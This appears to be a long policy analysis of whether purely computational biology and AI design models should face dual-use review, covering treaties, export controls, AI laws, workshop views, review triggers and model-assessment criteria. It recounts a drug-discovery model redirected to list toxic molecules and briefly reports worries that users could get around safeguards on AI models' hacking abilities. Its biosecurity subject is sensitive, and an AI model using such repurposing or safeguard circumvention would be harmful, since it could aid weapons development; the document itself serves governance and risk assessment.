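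The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to "develop" chemical weapons or to help anyone else do so, and it requires them to impose the same prohibitions on people in their territory. A calculation isn't itself a chemical weapon, because it contains no toxic chemical, but someone who computes a molecule's toxicity as a step towards a weapon may be breaking the law before buying any ingredients. A toxicologist who runs the same program to protect factory workers is not breaking it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) recounts a case in which researchers redirected a drug-discovery model to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Those researchers acted lawfully because they meant to expose a danger.

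The treaty on biological weapons has a similar purpose test. These tests cover computation without listing software, and they don't go out of date. They help reviewers much less, because applicants rarely have hostile intentions. Reviewers usually worry that readers will misuse a publication, but an author's peaceful purpose keeps it lawful whatever its readers intend. Enforcement is also difficult, because inspectors visit plants and count chemicals, and a computer program produces no chemicals to count.

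### Export controls and the advantage of publishing everything

The main US export rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They apply to physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, every item in the United States is subject to the rules unless an exclusion applies. Most exports need no licence. Whether one is needed depends on whether the item is on a control list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export.

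In Federal Register's *Commerce Control List* (2021), BIS added some biological software to the list. The rule covers software for machines that assemble DNA, if the software can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on software capable of contributing to biological weapons proliferation* traces the rule to a decision by the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological items. When BIS (2020) proposed the rule, it reasoned that someone could use such software to generate pathogens and toxins without acquiring any controlled organism. Research review rules based on materials can miss computational work for the same reason. The export rule is still narrow, because it covers only software that works with a listed type of machine. A model that only predicts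 what a mutation does would not obviously be covered.

A second control, BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, requires a licence to export any item that the exporter knows will be used to design or produce chemical or biological weapons, even if the item is not on a control list.

The regulations almost completely exempt published unclassified software and technology. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, they count as published once the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further, for instance from a library or an open website. The exemption also lets researchers send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers before publication if they intend to make it public on acceptance. A separate exclusion covers the results of fundamental research. The Project A team plans to release everything, so it would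 probably have no export problem.

If the committee recommends *managed access*, which means release only to vetted users or through a controlled interface, the model is no longer available to the public without restriction. The team may then need to work out whether it can legally share the model with a colleague in another country. Full release is legally simpler, partly because American courts are wary of restraining publication on constitutional grounds. This has a perverse effect for dangerous models, because the more cautious option is legally harder. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5 percent of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

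The government can make exceptions to the exemption. It has done so for some encryption software, and for computer files that are ready to load into a machine that makes firearm parts, even after someone has posted them online. There is no similar exception for biological design models. An exception modeled on the firearms rule might start with files that a machine can turn into the finished object without anyone having to interpret them.

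In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to AI models themselves. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Business Standard) reports that he cited his legal powers but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The reported worry, which didn't involve biology, was that users could get around safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce let some trusted organisations back in two weeks later and lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

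The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, points out that BIS had issued three advisory opinions since 2009 that treated remote use of software as not an export, provided that no code or technology is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which implies that BIS lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that export law is written for transfers of a definite thing from one party to another, and a model that answers questions online doesn't fit that description well. Commerce withdrew the controls before these points were settled, so a developer offering managed access to a design model can't be sure that the old opinions still protect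 it.

### Guidance from the WHO, Germany and China

The World Health Organization's 2022 *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* is voluntary. It recommends that governments, funders, institutions, publishers and scientists look for potential misuse throughout a project, including at publication. It treats computing and artificial intelligence as fields converging with biology and changing its risks, so a ministry that follows it has no reason to limit oversight to laboratory work. But its principles and checklists are meant for each country to adapt, and they don't specify how a committee should judge a trained model or when a computational project needs review.

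Germany's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, have recommended since 2014 that institutions set up ethics committees for "security-relevant research" in every discipline, not only biology. Their examples include computer science, because research on defending against computer viruses can also help people spread them. A German committee could therefore review Projects A, B and C without first deciding whether any of them was life sciences research. Ignoring a committee's advice usually carries no legal penalty, and researchers are largely responsible for submitting their own work for review.

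China's trial measures on the ethics review of science and technology are binding and have been in force since December 2023. They name artificial intelligence alongside the life sciences and medicine. Institutions in these fields must have a review committee if their research touches on sensitive ethical questions. Some algorithms, such as those able to mobilise public opinion, also need a second review by outside experts. None of the computational categories that need this second review is about weapons, so the measures were mostly written with other harms in mind.

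### What AI laws require of developers

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has passed no law giving federal agencies broad authority over AI. The European Union, California and New York have imposed legal duties on the largest developers. These duties depend on the size of the model and, in the two states, on the size of the company, so they are designed to cover computational work but apply to almost no academic groups.

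The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risk. A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those who sign it must always assess four risks, including the risk that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also write a framework describing their methods and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. They may redact the Office's copy only if national security law requires it. A US company with results from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) might need that exception. Any public version can be a summary that omits commercial secrets and anything that would weaken the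 safeguards.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face the heaviest requirements. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using models internally. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon is one of the listed ways a model could contribute.

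The California definition excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is close to the idea of uplift. A developer could also use it to argue that a compilation is harmless if its parts are public, an argument Judge Warren rejected in 1979. A future court would have to decide whether "substantially similar form" covers facts scattered over a hundred papers.

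Developers may redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law as amended and allows similar redactions. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California.

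If the company in Project C is large enough, it may have to disclose a summary of the trial's results. None of the three laws requires the company to submit the trial to a dual-use committee beforehand. Project A's protein model is far too small to fall under the state laws, and the European duties don't apply because it isn't general-purpose.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does it cover pure computation? | Who decides |
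|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent rules | Material: possession, use or transfer of listed agents and toxins | No | Federal regulators |
| Restricted Data (US) | Information: nuclear weapon design and related subjects | Yes, whoever produces it | Department of Energy; courts if the government sues |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose: anything other than a permitted use of a toxic chemical | Only as part of developing a weapon or helping someone to | National authorities and courts |
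| US export rules | Material, information and purpose, depending on the control | Sometimes; published work is mostly exempt | The exporter first, then BIS |
| WHO framework (2022) | Potential misuse of the life sciences | Yes in principle, without a specific test | Each country or institution |
| German recommendations | Potential misuse of research in any discipline | Yes | The researcher, advised by a local committee |
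| Chinese ethics review measures | Sensitive research, with AI named | Yes, but not mainly for weapons risks | Institutional committee; outside experts for listed work |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Yes, for the largest models | The developer, supervised by the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Computing power used in training; company revenue | Yes, for the largest models | The developer; the attorney general enforces |
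| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Yes, for the largest models, from January 2027 | The developer, supervised by a state office |

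## Should purely computational research be reviewed?

The rules described so far mostly do not cover purely computational research, except where it involves nuclear secrets or the largest AI models. Some biosecurity specialists consider this a serious gap. In a *Nature* article that Homeland Security Newswire summarises, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that DURC policies reflect new risks from artificial intelligence, while acknowledging the benefits to society of genetically modifying viruses. Others think reviewing software would slow useful science and stop very few attackers.

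The case for review has four premises:

1. People can do serious harm with knowledge as well as with dangerous material.
2. Computation can reduce the skill or labour that an attack takes.
3. Nobody can take back a digital release, so review has to come early.
4. Reviewers can recognise the dangerous cases.

These premises justify review only if it also does more good than harm. It may not if the work moves to places without reviewers, or if the delays fall mainly on people developing vaccines.

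Most of these issues came up at a two-day National Academies workshop in April 2025. Valda Vinson of the journal *Science* and Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University chaired it, and the speakers included journal editors, AI developers and a DNA manufacturer. The workshop was officially about how to share computational results, but participants kept returning to whether someone should assess the research before it starts. The proceedings report individual opinions, which the National Academies did not endorse. London thought that most computational biology raises little concern and that only a small portion is clearly DURC. Few participants disputed this, and they mostly argued about how to identify that portion and how burdensome doing so would be.

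### Harm from designs that nobody has made

Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos warned the workshop that "powerful biological designs and threats may not come from nature, but from code". Sean Ekins, one of the researchers who redirected a drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules, provided the best example. He had planned the exercise for a conference talk, and his team made none of the molecules. The article about it went online by mistake and stayed freely available for a month. People later contacted Ekins wanting to use the technology for malicious purposes, including designing chemical weapons, but he refused.

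The episode shows that a computational result can interest people who might misuse it before anyone has made anything physical. It is weaker evidence that the result was useful to them, since they asked Ekins for help.

Lynda Stuart's objection that designs are only hypotheses until someone makes them is compatible with the premise. It adds a step between the knowledge and the harm, and the difficulty of that step varies. She told the workshop that AI tools for designing molecules are very powerful because the task is relatively simple and data are plentiful. The tools cannot manage anything as complex as making a highly transmissible virus, because the necessary data are lacking. Gigi Gronvall added that the host matters as well as the microbe. For instance, H5N1 influenza seems to be more lethal in cats than in people, and current AI tools have trouble modelling such differences. The objection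 is therefore strong for new viruses and weaker for toxins, although Stuart said that designing toxins also takes extensive experiments.

### How much work a model saves

Stuart thinks AI currently helps biologists most with generating ideas. An attacker with a thousand ideas still has to find out which ones work, so a tool that discards the bad ones may be more useful than one that generates ideas. Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center pointed out that such a tool does not need to be perfectly accurate, and Stuart agreed that filtering matters more than design.

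A model that filters candidates can make a laboratory much more likely to find one that works, but it doesn't help a person who has no laboratory to test them. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory can test 20 candidates and each has a 1 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If the model selects candidates that each have a 10 percent chance, the figure rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, even though nine in ten of those candidates still fail on average.

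This is why many people say that laboratory work remains the bottleneck. A 2025 trial by the organisation Active Site provides some evidence, since AI models did not clearly improve the laboratory work of novices. One possible explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people struggle to learn from text. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND also studied the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If bad advice was part of the obstacle, better models could remove that part even if novices' hands-on skill did not improve.

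Computational design is advancing too. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Laboratory work is also becoming easier to buy. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, point to automated laboratories that researchers can pay to use remotely. Laboratory work is still a real bottleneck, but a committee that relies on it should check from time to time that this remains true.

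### Release is permanent, but early review knows less

One workshop participant said that people can always reconsider a decision to withhold something but can never reverse a decision to share it openly. Steinn Sigurðsson, who helps run a preprint server that receives about 20,000 papers a month, said that readers and archives copy a paper as soon as it appears, and that removing it later can draw attention to it. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory thought that a biological design system is hard to release in stages, because a person either has access to it or doesn't, and the developer loses control once anyone does.

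Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who served on the original NSABB, concluded that the publication stage is "way too late". Authors who dislike one journal's restrictions can submit to another. After the bird flu dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to give worrying papers extra review. It has asked authors for changes but has never rejected a paper on biosafety or biosecurity grounds.

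The asymmetry is real, but the workshop participant overstated it. Withholding a model can also do permanent damage, because a vaccine group that lacks a useful model during an outbreak loses months it can't recover. Early review is difficult because nobody can test a model before it exists, and even its developers may not foresee what it can do. Another participant cited software built to predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which other people later ran in reverse to design proteins.

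It makes sense to check a project twice. A short check before training comes while the team can still easily change its data or plans. A second check, before release, can use measurements of what the team has built.

### Do reviewers agree on what is dangerous?

Two companies gave the workshop very different accounts of working with outside reviewers. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, described a report his company had drafted with Microsoft on weaknesses in the systems that screen DNA orders. Experts reviewed it at length before publication, and their opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because the authors tended to keep removing information until everybody was satisfied.

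Nick Sofroniew's company, EvolutionaryScale, develops AI models of proteins. It asked outside experts whether a model would make harm more likely or lower the barriers to misuse, and whether the benefits of release outweighed the risks. The experts agreed fairly easily. Sofroniew thought this might be because the company had told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks and leave out imagined ones.

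His explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a committee should ask narrow questions. But reviewers who agree can still be wrong, and a committee that excludes speculative risks may miss the ones a new model creates. Diggans pointed out that nobody can check the reviewers' answers by making the proteins and seeing whether they are good weapons. Without that feedback, reviewers will struggle to learn from their mistakes. Imperiale doubted that most people doing this kind of review know what the concerns are. He had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined the NSABB.

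Livermore has started to extend its dual-use reviews to computational research, so such reviews are possible. But Brase, who described this work, said that the laboratory lacks the tools and policies to make consistent and defensible decisions about releasing models and data.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even good reviewers will raise many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that 10,000 computational proposals come in and 10 of them are dangerous. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. A screen catches 90 percent of the dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It finds 9 of the 10, and it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

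9 / (9 + 499.5) ≈ 1.8%

Reviewers would have to examine about 56 flagged projects for each dangerous one they found. Better training would help only up to a point. For half of the flags to be right, reviewers could wrongly flag no more than 9 of the 9,990 harmless proposals, an error rate below 0.1 percent, which committees judging untested software are unlikely to approach.

Diggans' experience suggests that a committee could do considerably worse than a single reviewer. Suppose five reviewers, judging independently, each wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless proposals, and one objection is enough to hold up a project. The committee then flags 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, of the harmless proposals, roughly 2,260 projects. Real reviewers influence each other and share some worries, so the true figure would be lower, but giving each of them a veto would still produce more false alarms than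 relying on a single reviewer.

Now suppose that a factual question, which the applicant can answer in a minute, selects 200 of the 10,000 proposals for the same screen. How well this works depends on how many of the dangerous projects are among the 200:

| Proposals that reach the screen | Dangerous ones found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Dangerous ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
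| All 10,000 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 1 |
| 200, including 9 dangerous | about 8 | about 10 | 46% | about 2 |
| 200, including 5 dangerous | 4 or 5 | about 10 | 32% | 5 or 6 |

A well-chosen question reduces false alarms by 98 percent and misses about one more dangerous project. A badly chosen one misses half the danger or more, but the committee might think it was doing well, because it would see that a third of its flags were right and never hear about the projects it missed. Anyone who adopts a narrow trigger should therefore examine a random sample of the proposals it lets through.

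The burden of false alarms depends on how long each one takes to resolve as well as how many there are. If each flag leads to a phone call and an hour's reading, 500 flags are a manageable nuisance for a large research system. If each one holds up a project for 90 days, the time the new federal body has to make a recommendation, they add up to about 125 years of delay, almost all of it for harmless work.

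### Work that moves elsewhere and defences that come late

Gronvall warned that stopping a line of research in the United States wouldn't prevent a biological weapon, because people could still do the work elsewhere. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological AI models, added that computational work is easier to move abroad than a laboratory. Oversight within the United States also has gaps. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that many developers don't care about journals and just post their tools online. Ekins told the workshop that he was the oversight at his company, because he owned it.

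A malicious group will never send its plans to a review committee, so review can only affect what legitimate researchers do and release. Keeping one of their models private makes a difference only if an attacker cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. This objection to review is therefore strong when several groups are close to the same result, and weak when one group is years ahead or holds data that nobody else has.

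Sigurðsson thought that restrictions usually delay the spread of information rather than prevent it. Another participant considered delay worthwhile because it could give people working on countermeasures a head start. That only works if the restrictions don't also slow those people down. EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of its ESM3 model as a precaution. The model stayed useful for most purposes but became worse at some tasks involving viruses. Sofroniew acknowledged that this made it less valuable to people who study viruses or develop vaccines. Stuart doubted that withholding data would stop a determined attacker, who could retrain the model on other data.

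Del Valle wanted a global system modelled on the control of nuclear technology. The comparison is of limited help because nuclear controls depend on scarce materials and large plants, and many participants noted that biology needs much less infrastructure. Diane DiEuliis of the National Defense University had a more modest aim. She described US policy as a series of small hurdles that together persuade an attacker to try something else. Attackers may be able to get around such a hurdle, but it should burden them more than it burdens everyone else.

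Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, argued that most computational tools are not high-risk, so strict controls on a few need not suppress the field. She is right if the review system can identify those few without delaying the rest, which depends largely on what triggers a review.

### Review everything

The simplest rule is to assess every computational project, which is close to what the 2026 policy requires under the broad reading. Some workshop participants wanted researchers to register computational projects in advance and assess the risks of even the safest ones. Most supporters of wide coverage had in mind a light process in which nearly all research passes quickly and a "yes" to a question such as "Could this increase virulence?" leads to closer review.

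This approach catches unusual cases that no list anticipates. It also makes researchers think about misuse at least once, which would have helped Ekins, who had no training in the subject. But unless the first stage is very quick, the approach produces the many false alarms shown in the first row of the table. One participant noted that computational work often moves faster than conventional review, so a committee that meets monthly may be assessing a version of the model that the team has already replaced.

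Even universal review can miss dangers that build up across several projects. One participant imagined a published study showing how to get from A to B and a new one showing how to get from B to C. A committee that looks only at the new study may find nothing wrong with it, although the two together show how to get from A to C.

### Review by what a model can do

Pannu and colleagues would assess biological AI models by their *capabilities of concern*, the things a model could do that would help someone cause large-scale harm. They derive these from the categories of worrying experiments that scientists and officials have debated for decades. They argue that lists of pathogens are easy to apply but miss new risks, partly because modern biotechnology combines parts of different organisms. In their view, developers should measure these capabilities before releasing a model, and decide in advance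 what score is too high and what they will do if the model reaches it.

The proposal gives priority to capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic in people, animals or plants. Poisons and diseases that don't spread come second because the damage they do is limited. That keeps the trigger narrow, but it gives lower priority to toxins, which Stuart thought were more feasible to design. When the paper came out, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of its example capabilities, concerning viruses that evade immunity. The trigger would therefore have caught very few models at the time, which is a point in its favour if the others were harmless.

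Measurement is a larger difficulty, because testing a dangerous prediction properly would mean making the dangerous thing. Evaluators therefore need proxy tasks, and a model's score on a proxy may overstate or understate its ability on the real task. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, assessed its biosecurity risk with a protein benchmark made for a different purpose. Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

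A capability test also can't be run until the model has been trained, so a committee reviewing a proposal has to guess the result. A 2023 US executive order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy, requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers can estimate the amount of computation before training, but it is a crude guide, because a small model of a dangerous property can pose more risk than a large model of ordinary proteins.

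### Review by training data

AI models learn from data, and useful biological data are expensive to produce. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controlling the most worrying data before AI developers get them, using five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The higher levels cover viral data from which a model could learn progressively more dangerous things, up to what makes a virus with pandemic potential worse than its natural form. Access rules tighten with each level, from logging who uses the data to approving each use in advance. For the top two levels, researchers would run their code inside a secure computing environment and take out only results that somebody had checked.

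Some evidence suggests that data matter this much. ESM3 and Evo 2 performed worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers left viral data out of the training set, and Evo 2 improved when researchers trained it further on viral data. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will function, without the laboratory measurements that their higher levels protect. If models learn to generalise from ordinary sequences, the levels will need revising.

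A data trigger is easier to apply than a judgement about possible misuse, and the investigator can apply it before collecting any data. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise DURC policies for relying on what scientists "reasonably anticipated", and want a national Pathogen Data Board to write objective rules. The rules would also bind privately funded scientists, set deadlines for decisions and allow appeals. The restrictions would lapse for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which partly addresses the concern that they would slow down defenders.

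The proposal covers only newly created data, so everything already published stays available. Its restricted levels cover only viruses, leaving data on bacteria, toxins and chemicals at level 0. The scheme also needs agreement from every country with significant biological laboratories, according to the proposal itself, because a dataset open in one country is effectively open everywhere.

### Wait until someone makes the design

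If designs are harmless until someone makes them, reviewers could skip computational work and review only laboratory work. Institutions already review laboratory work, and many people who want to physically make a genetic design have to order synthetic DNA. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes an earlier federal rule that required anyone with life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screened their orders. The rule relied heavily on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

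The policy that replaced it on 5 November 2026 is much stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and check orders above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorised, except during limited offline use. Violations carry penalties like those in the July research policy. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

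Experts gave the new US rules on synthetic DNA qualified praise, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays an article in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT regretted that only federally funded researchers have to comply, and hoped that suppliers would screen everyone anyway. Gronvall said that screening is necessary but is only one measure among many, and that it leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen.

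A law could cover private buyers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter calling for one. The AI companies have an interest in this, since every check on DNA suppliers weakens the case for checks on AI models, but the manufacturers were asking for rules that would bind themselves. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

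Screening is still far from complete. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from Sentinel Bio, which works on DNA security, sets two targets for 2030: more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. An attacker can choose where to order, so the suppliers that miss the targets matter more than the average supplier. Diggans also told the workshop that a pilot project found that AI-altered protein designs could get past some screening systems.

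Acting only at this stage leaves computational researchers almost entirely free and puts the check where harm becomes physically possible. It does not address toxic chemicals made without DNA, or misuse models, which can help an attacker plan without any physical product. It also depends on a single barrier, which a published design model may help people get around.

### How the four approaches treat Projects A and B

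The differences are clear in Project A, the model of a viral protein, and Project B, the staged model of an attack. Project C is left out because it is not purely computational.

| Trigger | When the check happens | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every project | Before work starts | Reviewed | Reviewed, if the rule extends beyond life sciences |
| Capability | After training, before release | Tested if better protein function could make the virus more dangerous | Not covered |
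| Training data | Before data collection or access | Not covered, because the measurements are already public | Not covered |
| Making the design | When someone orders DNA or plans an experiment | Covered only if someone builds a predicted variant | Not covered |

Only universal review covers Project B, because the other three approaches are meant to detect dangerous biology and Project B contains very little. That is a reason to ask every computational team a few quick factual questions, including whether its project sets out how an attack could succeed or fail. Full committee review of every project would be a poor use of experts. If a team answered "yes" to any of the questions, a specialist would review the project, and a team with a worrying design model would also have to test the model's capabilities before releasing it. Synthesis screening would remain a separate barrier for designs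 that the questions missed and for people who never answered them.

Institutions could start with questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether the team is using restricted data, and add others when checks of randomly sampled projects find risks that the first questions missed. Nobody has yet measured how often such questions would miss a dangerous project, so for now a "no" on the form is a reason to let a project proceed but weak evidence that the project is safe.

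## How to assess a predictive or design model

A few factual questions can pick out the design models among an institution's projects, but a specialist then has to judge each one. Six questions, asked in this order, should settle most cases:

1. What does the model predict?
2. How well have its developers validated the predictions?
3. What does it add to the best tool already available to the public?
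4. What skill and equipment would a user still need?
5. What benefit does it bring?
6. Does the risk lie in the trained model, the code, the data or the outputs?

A reviewer can often stop early, because if a model predicts nothing an attacker would want to know, there is no need to estimate the attacker's laboratory skills. Breakout groups at the National Academies workshop proposed broadly similar criteria, including predictive power, ease of use and benefit to society. Their seven headings did not include a comparison with existing tools, which probably changes more verdicts than any other criterion.

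### Predicting a property and designing for it

The property a model predicts usually matters more than the organism it concerns. A program that recognises a dangerous virus in a hospital sample is of little use to an attacker, but one that ranks changes to the same virus by how well they evade immunity could be very useful. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, makes a similar distinction. It focuses on tools that help people design or optimise something biological, plan experiments or build further tools, and mostly leaves aside tools for classification, interpretation and quality control.

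Separating predictive models from design models is a reasonable first step, but a predictor can become a crude design tool without any change to its code if someone runs it on thousands of candidates and keeps the highest scores. The reviewer should therefore imagine ranking candidates by the model's score and ask who would want the highest-scoring ones and who would want the lowest. For biological agents, the seven outcomes in the 2026 US policy are a convenient checklist, even though federal review under that policy doesn't cover the model itself.

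### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

Sean Ekins's team at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, deliberately changed its drug-discovery software to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022) reports that Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, was hosting a conference and had invited researchers to consider the security risks of new technology. According to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, the model generated, in six hours, tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the exercise in three pages.

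Nobody had reviewed the plan. Ekins told the National Academies workshop that he had done no benefit-risk assessment and had no plan for reducing the risk. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that NIH grants supported the research, but the grants came with no dual-use review, and the journal's outside reviewers saw the work only after the model had produced its list. The 2026 policy might not have changed much. A company applying for federal money would now have to attest that its project was not DGOF research, and this company could have done so truthfully, because nobody planned to make a biological agent.

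The article drew attention from government agencies, the media and the public after it went online by mistake. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to discover drugs. Ekins later said that he would probably not have published the work if he had foreseen the consequences. In a second paper, he and his co-authors advised scientists to consult experts in ethics and AI, seek training in dual-use issues and accept oversight.

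Critics replied that nobody had synthesised any of the molecules, so the list contained predictions rather than weapons. Von Csefalvay (2022) responded that April in *A different shade of grey*, calling the spectre of AI-invented chemical weapons "unreasonable" and adding that the world already has enough such agents. Both points weaken the case that the list itself was a serious danger. An attacker who can make a known agent has little reason to try an untested one.

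Neither point refutes the authors' warning that people could easily misuse drug-discovery software, but they didn't need tens of thousands of candidate poisons to support it. If they had consulted a reviewer beforehand, the reviewer could have suggested a much smaller demonstration, or one that reversed the search using a harmless property. There would then have been much less to protect when the article was published by accident.

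### How well the predictions hold up

Developers usually validate a model by withholding some measurements during training and checking its predictions against them. This requires no new experiments, but the withheld measurements often resemble the training data. New laboratory tests on unfamiliar designs are more convincing. The reviewer should find out which kind of test the developers ran and on which property, since a model that predicts a protein's shape well may still predict its effect on a living animal badly.

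Overall accuracy is a poor guide when successes are rare. The reviewer needs the hit rate, which is the share of successes among the designs a user would actually test. For example, a manufacturer might want a laundry detergent enzyme that works in cold water and have 100,000 candidate designs, of which 100 work. A model that labels every design a failure is useless, yet it is right 99.9 percent of the time. A second model picks out 2,500 designs, of which 50 work. Its accuracy is only 97.5 percent, because it wrongly picks 2,450 designs and misses 50 good ones. But a manufacturer who tests its picks will find that 1 in 50 works, instead of 1 in 1,000.

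Nobody should make dangerous designs just to measure how many of them work. Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that EvolutionaryScale tests its protein models on peaceful proxy tasks instead. Héctor García Martin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warned that predictions get worse when safety concerns rule out laboratory tests, and suggested running risky experiments under strict controls in government facilities. For most models, the risk would outweigh the benefit, because the experiment could create the agent that the review is meant to prevent.

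Another participant thought precautions were justified if there was a 50 percent chance that a pool of candidates contained something highly concerning. A weak predictor can meet that standard. If 1 in 50 of its designs works, a pool of 35 has about a 51 percent chance of containing at least one that works (1 − 0.98³⁵). But a pool of about 700 random designs would also meet the standard. Whether a pool meets it therefore depends as much on the pool's size as on the model, and the standard does not measure what the model contributes.

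### What the model adds to the best public tool

If each test succeeds independently with probability p, the expected number of tests up to and including the first success is 1/p. The detergent manufacturer expects to run 1,000 tests without a model and 50 with the new model, a saving of 950 tests, even though 49 of every 50 picks fail.

Now suppose a free public tool already achieves a hit rate of 1 in 60. Anyone can use it to get down to 60 tests per hit, so the new model cuts only 10 more tests.

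| Method | Hit rate | Expected tests | Chance of a success within 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Public tool | 1 in 60 | 60 | 57% |
| New model | 1 in 50 | 50 | 64% |

A slightly better predictor can therefore add very little, even if the imperfect one before it mattered a great deal. Developers have an incentive to advertise the saving of 950 tests, so the reviewer should ask how the new model compares with the public tool.

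Developers can rarely measure an improvement as small as a rise in hit rate from 1 in 60 to 1 in 50. If they test 300 designs and 6 work, the estimated hit rate is 1 in 50, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 135 to 1 in 23. They would need to test roughly 25,000 designs from each tool to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the two rates, so a reviewer can treat the tools as equals. If the new model's hit rate were 1 in 5, about 40 tests of each tool would be enough to show the difference.

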